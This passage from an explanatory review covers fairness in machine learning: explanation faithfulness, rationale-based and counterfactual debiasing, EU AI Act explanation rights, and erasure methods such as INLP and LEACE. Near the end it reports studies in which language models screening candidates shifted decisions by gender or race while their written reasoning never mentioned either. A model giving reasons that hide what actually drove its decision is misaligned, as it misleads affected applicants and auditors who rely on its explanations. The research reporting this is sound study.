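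A model can use an attribute without producing unequal results for groups, and the reverse is also possible. The refused person still has a grievance, because the ordinary model would have approved the loan and the debiased one would have approved it for someone in group 0 with the same measurement. The counterfactual explanation accurately describes how the model treats that person, but someone who took it as evidence about approval rates would draw the wrong conclusion.

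*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that if the inputs' contributions follow the same distribution in both groups, the predictions satisfy demographic parity. The converse does not hold, because contributions that differ between groups can cancel out.

A model isn't necessarily fair just because the protected attribute has no importance. Begley and colleagues retrained their ordinary Adult network with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The importance of sex fell to zero and accuracy stayed the same. But the new network agreed with the old one on more than 98% of people, and the parity gap shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship had grown to replace that of sex. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*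 calls this "correlation laundering".

An importance score for sex is therefore hard to interpret whether it is high or low. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. If a model doesn't use a sensitive attribute, the attribute won't appear in the explanation, and a reader learns little about fairness. If the explanation does include a score for the attribute, it is unclear how to interpret that score.

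Begley and colleagues' version avoids both mistakes, because shifting importance from sex to marital status cannot change the total. But like a linear adversary, it can fail to detect a large difference in approval rates between two groups with equal average scores.

### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

An explanation may also misdescribe the model. For text, He and colleagues and Majumder and colleagues test for this with two scores, which they take from an earlier benchmark called ERASER. Let p(words) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads only those words. Then

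sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)

Sufficiency should be low, because the model should give nearly the same answer from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model's confidence should fall without the rationale. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "professor" for the invented biography "She teaches physics at NYU and loves sailing".

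| Proposed rationale | Probability from it alone | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teaches physics at NYU" | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| "teaches" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "loves sailing" | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The longest phrase passes both tests. "Teaches" somewhat supports the answer, but the model can reach the answer without it, and "loves sailing" has almost no effect on the answer.

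These formulas don't require the model to choose the words itself. An engineer could take the ten words with the largest Shapley values, delete everything else, and run the adversarial model again. The blank cells in the published results therefore show only that nobody tested explanations of this model's decisions, not that such explanations are unfaithful. An extractor does have an advantage, because if the classifier reads only the extracted words, they are sufficient by design, whereas words chosen afterwards may miss something the model used.

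Neither score measures fairness. If the model had called the woman a nurse purely because of the word "she", then "she" would be a perfectly faithful rationale. He et al. found a milder case when they gave a gender classifier only the words that a model without debiasing had selected for predicting professions. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.98, the same as on whole biographies.

Making a classifier fairer doesn't seem to make its explanations more faithful either. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) covers models that predict occupations from biographies and human rights violations from court cases. On the court cases, the ordinary model scored 77.4 for faithfulness and the fairness methods scored between 77.0 and 78.8 (higher is better), according to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026). Models built to extract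 rationales had larger performance gaps between groups on both datasets, so a model that shows its reasons isn't necessarily fairer.

### A gender score for a model with no rationale

Majumder and colleagues also compare the models by "Bias F1", which they describe as the success of a ready-made gender detector on each model's rationales. A lower score means the rationales contain less gender information. The adversarial model scores 0.35, although it has no rationales to test.

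The detector must have read something else, and it can't have been the original biographies, because every model receives the same ones and the ordinary network scores 0.98. He and colleagues, who report nearly the same figures, left this score blank for INLP because they didn't have its code. That suggests they needed something the model computes, such as its representation or its predictions, but neither paper identifies it.

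If the detector's input was a representation, the low score means little, because a detector trained on one network's vectors tends to fail on another's. If its input was the predicted occupations, the score measures how much those occupations reveal about gender, which is closer to a parity gap. Either way, the score doesn't measure the same thing as the 0.38 that Majumder and colleagues report for their own model, where the detector's input was selected words, so the two numbers are not a basis for ranking the models.

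Even the 0.38 needs a second test because, like the adversarial model's score, it is below chance. The detector may have given nearly everyone the same answer. A new detector trained on the selected words might predict the protected attribute much more accurately.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

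The right may have little practical effect yet. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But an amendment published in July, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The right depends on that classification, so a refused borrower will probably struggle to enforce it before then. The Act will cover most systems already in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly.

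In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. A lender could base that statement on Shapley values, but adversarial debiasing can make the true reasons awkward to state. The reasons for the toy model's refusal would include the applicant's membership of group 1, and the Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex.

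## Which debiasing methods do give explanations?

Some debiasing methods show which words influenced each prediction. Others produce an altered image or record so people can see what the method changed. Research on the word-based methods also argues that a model should use sensitive information sparingly and openly instead of erasing the protected attribute.

### Selecting words and penalising gendered ones

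He and colleagues train two extractors that each assign every word in a text a probability of being selected. The first learns which words predict gender. They then freeze it and train the second, which picks words that predict a person's profession and passes only those to a classifier. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(1 − p), which is 0 for a word the extractor ignores and 2.3 for a word with p = 0.9.

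Let bᵢ be the gender score of word i, tᵢ its task score and τ a threshold. The penalty on the word is

D(i) = tᵢ + (bᵢ − τ) if bᵢ > τ, and 0 otherwise

Training minimises the task loss, plus a term that discourages selecting many words, plus γ times the sum of the penalties. The table applies the formula to the sentence "He is a congressman and he is good at singing", with invented probabilities and τ = 1.

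| Word | Gender score | Task score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 3.00 | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| congressman | 2.30 | 2.30 | 3.60 |
| singing | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0 |

Because the gender extractor is frozen, training can reduce the penalty on "congressman" only by lowering the word's task score, which reduces the penalty by at most 2.30γ. Suppose that dropping the word would raise the task loss by 2.9, since the rest of the sentence suggests a singer. With γ = 1, the reduction is too small to offset that rise, so the model keeps the word. With γ = 2, the model drops it and probably gives the wrong answer. If the biography also mentioned votes in the House, dropping "congressman" would raise the task loss much less, because the model could rely on those words instead. He and colleagues give a similar example, in which "teaches" and "NYU" replace "professor".

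The formula is cruder than He and colleagues' description of it. The term bᵢ − τ is constant during training, so a word far above the threshold gets no more pressure than one just above it. Setting τ to the lowest gender score would put the same pressure on almost every word, gendered or not, whereas they say it would remove all gendered words.

### How well word selection works

On the 28-occupation biographies, the method was 79.6% accurate, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary network that read the full text. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.054. Replacing randomly chosen answers from the ordinary network with "professor" until the gap was that small would reduce its accuracy to about 45%, so the method easily passes the test that the adversarial baseline failed.

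A ready-made gender classifier's F1 score fell from 0.984 on the full biographies to 0.375 on the selected words, though a newly trained one might do better.

He and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. One chose the least gendered words after training, and the other used raw probabilities instead of scores.

| Version | Accuracy | Gender F1 | Words kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
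|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least gendered words | 70% | 0.45 | 36% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Raw probabilities | 73% | 0.50 | 65% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Full method | 80% | 0.38 | 65% | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The full method keeps about two thirds of the words, so its explanation scores are less impressive than they look. Almost any model would lose confidence if someone deleted two thirds of its input, so the comprehensiveness of 0.52 is best compared with the 0.44 of the version that kept just as many words. A rationale that long also leaves a reader with most of the biography to check.

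On toxic comments, the method matched the full-text model's F1 of 0.73, but its comprehensiveness was 0.00, meaning that deleting the words given as reasons left the model's confidence unchanged. Its predictions therefore didn't depend on those words. In a third experiment, on text generation, a race classifier scored 0.62 on both the debiased output and the output of ordinary GPT-2, an early language model.

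### Letting people correct the reasons

Majumder and colleagues let people edit the rationales of a trained model. Ten volunteers without training in machine learning, half of them women, saw each prediction along with the scores of the words behind it. They typed comments such as "Angela Lindvall is a woman's name". GPT-3, a language model, used each comment to label every word's gender score as high, low or unchanged. The system combined these labels with the old scores, then updated the task scores and the prediction without changing the model's weights.

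| Version | Accuracy | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 81.1% | 0.98 |
| Word selection, no feedback | 80.1% | 0.38 |
| Feedback, prediction fixed | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Feedback, prediction free to change | 85.2% | 0.33 |

The feedback rows show the better of two methods for updating the task scores. This method adjusts the network's internal state by gradient steps until the gender scores match the feedback. The other method, which reapplies the threshold penalty, reached 83.9%.

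The test used 500 biographies, so a gain of 5.1 points means about 25 more correct answers. That is probably more than luck if both figures come from the same biographies, but they may not. An accuracy of 80.1% would mean 400.5 correct answers out of 500, so that figure must be an average of several runs or come from a different set.

A bigger problem is that the volunteers added information. A person who reads a biography usually knows the profession at once, and in the last version the volunteers could steer the model away from an answer that seemed wrong. Majumder and colleagues conclude that feedback separates gender from profession better than training does, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that people read better than a small network. They had no comparison group that corrected predictions without seeing the gender scores, so they could not tell the two explanations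 apart. When they used GPT-3 to select the words, accuracy was already 84.0% before any feedback, and the final result was not significantly different from the original system's.

The interface relies on GPT-3 to interpret comments, but in a separate test GPT-3 interpreted only 72% of comments correctly, and 60% of those that concerned three or more separate parts of the text. The system also does not retain corrections, so a user has to repeat them whenever the model makes the same mistake. For a lender with thousands of applications, correction by hand is more useful for finding faults than for making decisions.

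### Keeping the fair representation readable

Quadrianto and colleagues train a network to turn each input into a fairer version of the same kind, such as a photograph or a census record with the same columns, rather than into an unreadable vector. Training penalises three things: wrong predictions from the new version, large changes to the original, and any statistical dependence between the new version and gender among people with a positive label. It also rewards dependence between gender and the difference between the two versions, so that the network should remove the gendered part.

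They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by predicting which faces people had labelled attractive. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.6% to 80.2%, while the gap in true positive rates between women and men narrowed from 33.8 percentage points to 18.7. The rate for men rose from 57.0% to 65.6% and the rate for women fell from 90.8% to 84.3%, so more than two fifths of the narrowing came from the lower rate for women.

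The altered pictures show that this happened because the network coloured men's lips and changed the area around their eyes. A second version worked on lists of facial features instead of pixels. Of 647 men whom the classifier newly recognised as attractive, 641 had gained "heavy makeup" and 639 "lipstick". Many people would object to a system that makes men count as attractive by adding makeup, but nobody could have spotted the problem if the method had produced only a vector of numbers.

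On the Adult census data, logistic regression was more accurate on the readable, altered records than on representations from Beutel and colleagues' adversarial method (84.2% versus 81.8%), and the gap was slightly smaller (5.6 points versus 5.9). The main visible change to the records was in the "wife" category, an obvious stand-in for sex.

Wang and colleagues used a similar idea to picture what an adversary removes. A network produces a mask that darkens parts of a photograph, and the adversary tries to guess gender from what is left. The mask network minimises

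β · |x − x̂| + L_task − λ · L_adv

where x̂ is the masked photograph and β sets how strongly training protects the original image. In some pictures the mask covered the whole person, and in others only the face or clothing. It tended to spare objects that the task required, such as a frisbee or a bench.

These pictures don't explain the model that worked best, because its adversary acted inside the network, where its changes can't be viewed as images. On the object photographs, masking lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 2 points, compared with about 5.5 for the internal adversary. On the action photographs, masking removed less than half as much leakage as the internal adversary and reduced task performance more. The pictures suggest what kind of clue an adversary uses, but the internal adversary also removed clues that the mask left in place.

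### Generating a counterfactual face

Joo, Han and colleagues, in *Constructing Fair Latent Space for Intersection of Fairness and Explainability* (2025), keep gender in the representation but separate it from the label. They start with an image generator that is already trained and can turn a face into a vector and back. They then train an invertible network, whose every step can be reversed, to rearrange that vector into two blocks, one for the label, such as "attractive", and one for gender. Within the label block, training pulls together the vectors of men and women with the same label and pushes apart those of people of the same gender with different labels.

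Since every step is reversible, an engineer can change one block and generate the resulting face. Moving the label block towards "attractive" shows what the classifier associates with attractiveness. Moving only the gender block shows a person of another gender with the same attractiveness score. In the original generator, making a man's face more attractive also made it look more like a woman's. Joo and colleagues generated 1,000 faces at each of several steps towards "attractive" and used a separate image classifier to count the genders. The slope of the gender trend fell from 8.06 in the original generator to 0.97 after debiasing.

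The method costs a lot of accuracy on two of the three CelebA tasks.

| Task | Accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 78.1% → 75.2% | 52.9% → 70.4% | 33.4 → 5.9 | 51.2 → 25.5 |
| Young | 83.5% → 74.6% | 22.8% → 73.1% | 25.8 → 3.4 | 26.3 → 13.2 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 89.4% → 78.2% | 24.2% → 76.0% | 18.4 → 1.6 | 15.2 → 6.7 |

The worst-served groups gained a great deal, so this is much better than levelling down. Joo and colleagues attribute the limits on accuracy to the frozen generator, but their term-by-term results for "attractive" suggest another cause: the last term they added, which forces the representation towards a bell-shaped distribution. It reduced the equalized odds gap further, from 14.8 points to 5.9, but also lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 75.2%.

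The label block also contains information about gender. With a parity gap of 25.5 points, someone who guessed gender from the "attractive" prediction alone would be right about 63% of the time if the groups were the same size. The generated faces can look convincingly separated even with that much gender information left in the label block.

### Explanations that only the training process uses

DVGE, the method that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*, propose, has "explanation" in its name but shows users nothing. They train an encoder without any labels and then a classifier d that predicts gender from h. While the task head g learns, they feed it an altered representation:

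h′ = h + clip(η₁ · ∇d(h) − η₂ · ∇g(h))

The gradients act as saliency maps of h. The first term shifts h so that gender is harder to predict, and the second shifts it so that the task label is easier to predict. The clip limits the size of the change, and η₁ and η₂ set the strengths of the two terms.

A new gender classifier trained on h was 79.8% accurate. On h′ its best accuracy was 64.8%, at the strongest setting tested, compared with 73.6% after simply deleting the dimension assigned to gender. But the finished system uses h, not h′, so it relies on the head having learned to ignore gender, which is as easy to read from h as before. The method's advantage over an adversary is that a company can protect a different attribute without retraining the encoder.

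*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used explanation techniques to measure how much hate speech detectors relied on words naming a race, gender or religion in each prediction. The researchers then replaced those words with ones for another group and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. The best explanation techniques reliably picked out the predictions that changed most. They were poor at identifying the fairest of several models, and repeating the word swap on validation data worked better for that.

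Adding a penalty on this reliance to the training loss, much as He and colleagues do, narrowed several gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. However, such training can hide bias from the explanations without removing it. This happened with explanation techniques based on attention, the weights a language model places on each word, especially when the penalty also used attention. Deleting a word and measuring the effect still revealed the bias. An auditor should therefore use a different technique from the one used in training.

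### Language models that state their reasons

Large language models can write out reasons in plain sentences, which seems to make extractors unnecessary. *DR.GAP* (2025) applies the principle of sparing use to them. It looks for a chain of reasoning r that maximises

I(r; answer | question) − λ · I(r; stereotype | task content)

so it penalises stereotyped information only beyond what the content of the task justifies. Here λ weights that penalty and no adversary is involved. The method never calculates these quantities. It generates examples of gender-neutral reasoning, checks and refines them, and places the best in the model's prompt.

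A neutral chain of reasoning is of little use if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, and several studies suggest that it often doesn't. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender. They turned this comparison into a general score, the correlation between how much each fact in a question changes the answers and how often the explanations mention it.

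Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found, in a more realistic test, that a model's written reasoning can omit a bias that affects its decisions. They asked language models to screen real résumés, changing only the candidate's name. Instructions against bias worked in simple prompts, but when the prompts described a real company or a highly selective process, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. One model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases.

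Asking for more reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five open models questions whose only correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% for one model on one benchmark, and lowered it from 85% to 68% for another model on another. The reasoning was about as logically coherent when the final answer was biased as when it was correct. Pearman and colleagues also conclude that bias stays in the hidden layers, because a small classifier could predict the model's answer from them. This is weaker evidence, since the hidden layers determine the answer whether or not it is biased.

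*Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several prompting strategies, including having a model explain stereotypes to itself, and found none that worked consistently across models. Language models are also poor at judging other models' reasons. In a study by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of 4,000 predictions as biased, but those were less sensitive to swapping group words than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, but still worse than a simple gradient calculation.

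### Sparing use or erasure?

He et al.'s strongest argument concerns words like "congressman". Erasing such words would remove information needed for the answer, while a visible rationale lets someone judge whether the model used them fairly. Their results support the practical part of this argument, since accuracy fell by less than two points.

Even when the selected words are visible, a reader may miss the gender information they carry. The penalty applies to one word at a time, so a dozen words just below the threshold can reveal gender together, as weak clues do in a lender's columns. The extractor also reads the whole text before choosing words, so it could learn to keep some harmless word for men and drop it for women. The classifier would then receive gender through a rationale that looks neutral. Only a new attacker trained on the selected words could rule this out.

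A model's use of a protected attribute can also be visible and still unfair. In an example that He and colleagues call fair, the model keeps "homosexuals" as evidence that a comment is toxic because the word often appears in abusive comments. But such a model may also flag gay people who write about themselves, and displaying the word doesn't help them. He and colleagues suggest notifying users when a model relies on such words, but the user who then decides what to do may not be the person affected.

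The hiring studies are the strongest evidence for erasure. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models preferred women when assessing Japanese résumés, and telling them to disregard name and gender did not remove the preference. The study concludes that a remedy must address the name itself. But deleting names isn't enough. When Karvonen and Marks removed them and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges. Their remedy was to find the directions in the models' hidden layers that separate the groups and move every input to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

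The design of those experiments favours erasure, because the résumés differed only in a name or a college and race had no bearing on who was qualified. They contained no word like "congressman", which reveals gender but also helps predict the answer. Where an attribute has no legitimate role, as in most lending and hiring, using it sparingly has little advantage over erasing it, and a law that forbids any use of the attribute also forbids small, visible use. Where a gendered word does help predict the answer, an engineer can test whether the model uses it for its meaning or for its gender by replacing "congressman" with "member of Congress". If the prediction changes, the model was relying on gender, whatever its rationale shows.

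## When does another way of removing the attribute work better?

Adversarial debiasing requires retraining a network, knowing the protected attribute of the people in the training data, and searching for a workable λ. Several alternatives have fewer requirements. Some edit the representation h of a finished network, some replace the adversary with a formula that measures dependence, and others leave h alone and change the training data or the cut-offs. A few come with proofs that aren't possible with an adversary.

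### Deleting directions from a finished representation

A linear classifier predicts group from a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so its weights define one direction in the latent space. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains such a classifier and deletes the component of every h along its direction. INLP then trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing. The encoder stays frozen, so only the task head needs retraining.

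Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors. At first a linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP it was right only 49.3% of the time. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns from data which directions to remove, cut the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" left it at 80.7%.

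Repeated deletion can also destroy useful information. Suppose h has two numbers. The first, h₁, is a repayment score of 1 or −1 that is unrelated to group. The second, h₂, equals h₁ + 1 for people in group 1 and h₁ − 1 for people in group 0. The table shows the four equally common cases. It adapts an example from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which proposes the method in the last column.

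| Group | Original h | INLP, round 1 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The difference h₂ − h₁ exactly determines a person's group, so INLP deletes that direction first. The group averages still differ after this step: they are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A second round deletes the only remaining direction, so everyone ends up at (0, 0) and the repayment score is lost.

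Mean projection deletes the direction that joins the two group averages, which here is the h₂ axis. One projection makes the averages equal. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

LEACE also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible average squared change to h. In the example that change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection and 3 for both rounds of INLP. For two groups the formula is

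r(h) = h − c · [cᵀS⁻¹(h − m)] / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

where m is the average of h, S is its covariance matrix and c lists the covariance of each number in h with group. Here it replaces h₂ with h₁. A lender whose existing head approves anyone with h₂ above zero could keep using it after LEACE, whereas after mean projection h₂ is zero for everyone.

The difference is large in real networks. To hide each word's part of speech in BERT, INLP deleted 360 of 768 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully hiding it, while LEACE deleted 17. On the 28-occupation biographies, LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and INLP from 80.9% to 75.2%.

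INLP lost more accuracy on skewed tweets, where one dialect group wrote 80% of the happy tweets. Accuracy fell from 84% to 67% as the gap in true positive rates between the dialect groups narrowed from 45 points to 15. On balanced tweets, where dialect doesn't help predict sentiment, accuracy after INLP was 75%. A classifier that only ignored dialect should do about as well on the skewed tweets, so INLP had probably removed information about sentiment too.

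### What the proof covers

Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear predictor of group can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average h.

1. For a convex loss, such as the logarithmic loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average h (Jensen's inequality).
2. If both groups have the same average, that lower limit is the loss from giving everyone the same prediction.

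An adversary's failure to predict the attribute during training gives no comparable guarantee. But the theorem covers average losses, not decisions, so groups with equal average scores can still have very different approval rates, as they can with a linear adversary.

The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear attackers. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered the gender of 85.0% of the words. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same weakness in LEACE, using four image encoders and 85 pairs of facial attributes. They scored attackers by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5. A linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903.

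Equalising the averages does not ensure equal error rates either. On the biographies, LEACE cut the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 without any retraining of the head. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the head on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. INLP reduced the gap to 0.095, probably because each of its classifiers learned to predict gender within a single profession.

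### Erasing group overall or within each label

The invented lender shows why that choice matters. Suppose h contains a score that averages 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters in both groups. Once the label is known, the score doesn't help predict group. But 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay, so the overall averages are 0.6 and 0.3. An eraser could equalise them by adding 0.3 to every score in group 1. Defaulters would then average 0.3 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so the score would help predict group among people with the same label.

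He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. When the label and the attribute are correlated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each label unless it removes all linear information about the label. This is the linear form of the clash between demographic parity and equalized odds. Their remedy, TC-LEACE, applies LEACE within each label. Fitting it requires both the label and the attribute, but the same formula can then be applied to everyone.

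They tested it on a hospital's chest X-rays. The vectors had to still help detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest.

| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
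| Attacker predicting the tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear head's loss and hid the tube just as effectively, though neither method hid it well. Most of the facial attributes are only weakly correlated. On these attributes, TC-LEACE helped mainly with the most strongly correlated third, and its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant.

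A cruder method subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, much like adding 0.3 to every score in group 1. It did harm, raising a neural attacker's AUC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors.

### Matching whole distributions during training

Two groups can have equal averages but differ in spread or shape, so some training methods replace the adversary with a formula that compares the groups' whole distributions. The formula can use the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(ith) over a group, computed for many values of t. Two groups have the same characteristic function only if their distributions are the same. For the scores above, its magnitude at t = 5 is 1 in group 0 and cos(1.5) = 0.07 in group 1, even though the groups' averages are equal.

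Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the joint distribution of two quantities is from what it would be if the two were independent. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a decision and a group, this measure is a weighted sum of parity gaps. For the lender that approves 56% of group 0 and 38% of group 1, with groups of equal size and distances measured by adding absolute differences, it equals the parity gap of 0.18.

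In training, they apply the measure to the hidden layers of two networks, one for the task and one that predicts the attribute, and minimise

L_task + β · (dependence between the two hidden layers)

where β sets the weight on fairness. The attribute network can learn from a different dataset, so the task data need no attribute labels. That suits companies that may not collect them, but the network's mistakes about group carry over into the fairness term. The method may not escape the difficulties of adversarial training either. The Wasserstein distance is itself a maximum over a class of functions, so anyone who estimates it by training a network to find that maximum is back to a minimax problem.

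*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) presents FaRM, which spreads out each group's vectors so that neither group forms a recognisable cluster. It measures spread by the number of bits needed to store the vectors at a fixed precision. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that FaRM works well with small samples and faulty labels. But they have no principled way to choose the network that transforms the vectors, and they needed four layers for some datasets and seven for another.

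### Erasing nonlinear information

Nonlinear erasers edit a finished representation, as LEACE does, but are designed to stop neural attackers as well as linear ones. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP by training a neural classifier in each round and moving each h along that classifier's gradient to a point where the classifier can't distinguish the groups.

Obliviator, the method that Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) present in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, uses HSIC, the dependence measure behind the best trade-off in the FFB benchmark. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of two quantities and, with a suitable choice of functions, is zero only if the quantities are independent. A small network turns h into a new vector h′ so as to minimise roughly

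HSIC(h′, a) − τ₁ · HSIC(h′, h) − τ₂ · HSIC(h′, y)

where τ₁ and τ₂ weight the information worth keeping. A second step picks the functions of h′ that covary most with h and y and not at all with a. The result is the input to the next round. Without task labels, the engineer drops the last term.

Akbari and colleagues attacked each version of h′ with several nonlinear classifiers and recorded the most successful. On tweets and biographies encoded by a fine-tuned BERT, the best of the earlier methods, which included FaRM, INLP and an adversarial scrubber, left attackers 12 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator left them at about chance.

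With task labels, hiding race in the tweets barely reduced accuracy. Hiding gender in the biographies reduced it more, but the drop was much smaller with vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than with vectors from BERT. Skewed training data made the trade-off worse. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects what a particular encoder has learned rather than a real link between gender and profession. That can be only partly right, because men and women are unevenly spread across the occupations, so the base-rate floor applies however good the encoder is.

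Attackers did no better than chance on three datasets, which is strong evidence that the attribute was removed, but not proof. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging h, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, h could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Changing the data or the cut-offs

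A lender that makes one kind of decision may not need to clean h at all. Reweighting gives each training example the weight

P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

In the invented town, 300 people in group 0 and 150 in group 1 repaid. If repayment were unrelated to group, each figure would be 225. Repayers therefore get a weight of 0.75 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1, and defaulters get 1.375 and 0.79. In the weighted data, 45% of each group repays, so postcode no longer helps to predict repayment. The method works with almost any learner and doesn't use a person's group at decision time. But it guarantees nothing about the finished model. In the comparisons by Han, Shen and colleagues, it beat adversaries on tweets but not on biographies.

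Threshold adjustment sets a separate cut-off for each group on a finished model's scores. Achieving equalized odds may also require making some decisions at random. In the earlier exam example, the college could raise the better-off group's error rate from 2.3% to the other group's 6.7% by deciding about 9% of the better-off group's cases with a coin toss. This is levelling down, because it makes decisions worse for one group without improving them for the other. The original gap is only 4.4 points, so if the college accepted a gap of 5 points, it would not have to change anything.

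Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more elaborate methods improve on this. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets with 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Five come from a US census survey and concern income, commuting, health insurance, moving house and employment, with race as the protected attribute. For each of these tasks, they trained 1,000 models with random settings, covering 20 combinations of four standard learners with five fairness methods or none.

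Earlier studies often compared a fair model built on a strong learner with adjusted cut-offs on a weak one, or approximate fairness with exact fairness. To account for the difference in learners, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fair model by choosing the cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, with no fairness limit, which shows how good its underlying scores are. They then take the model that is most accurate after unprocessing and adjust its cut-offs to every level of equalized odds, so that methods can be compared at the same level of fairness.

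On every dataset, this one model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Adjusting cut-offs was also fast, while one rival method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. The result agrees with a 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues that the method is close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible.

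None of the five rival methods used an adversary, so the study doesn't show directly that adjusted cut-offs beat adversarial debiasing. It also covers only tabular data, not text or images, and tests only equalized odds. Still, anyone who proposes an adversary for lending or census tables should first show that it beats adjusted cut-offs. The usual reason to reject adjusted cut-offs is legal, because the decision-maker has to know each applicant's group and treat applicants with equal scores differently depending on their group.

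### Editing a language model

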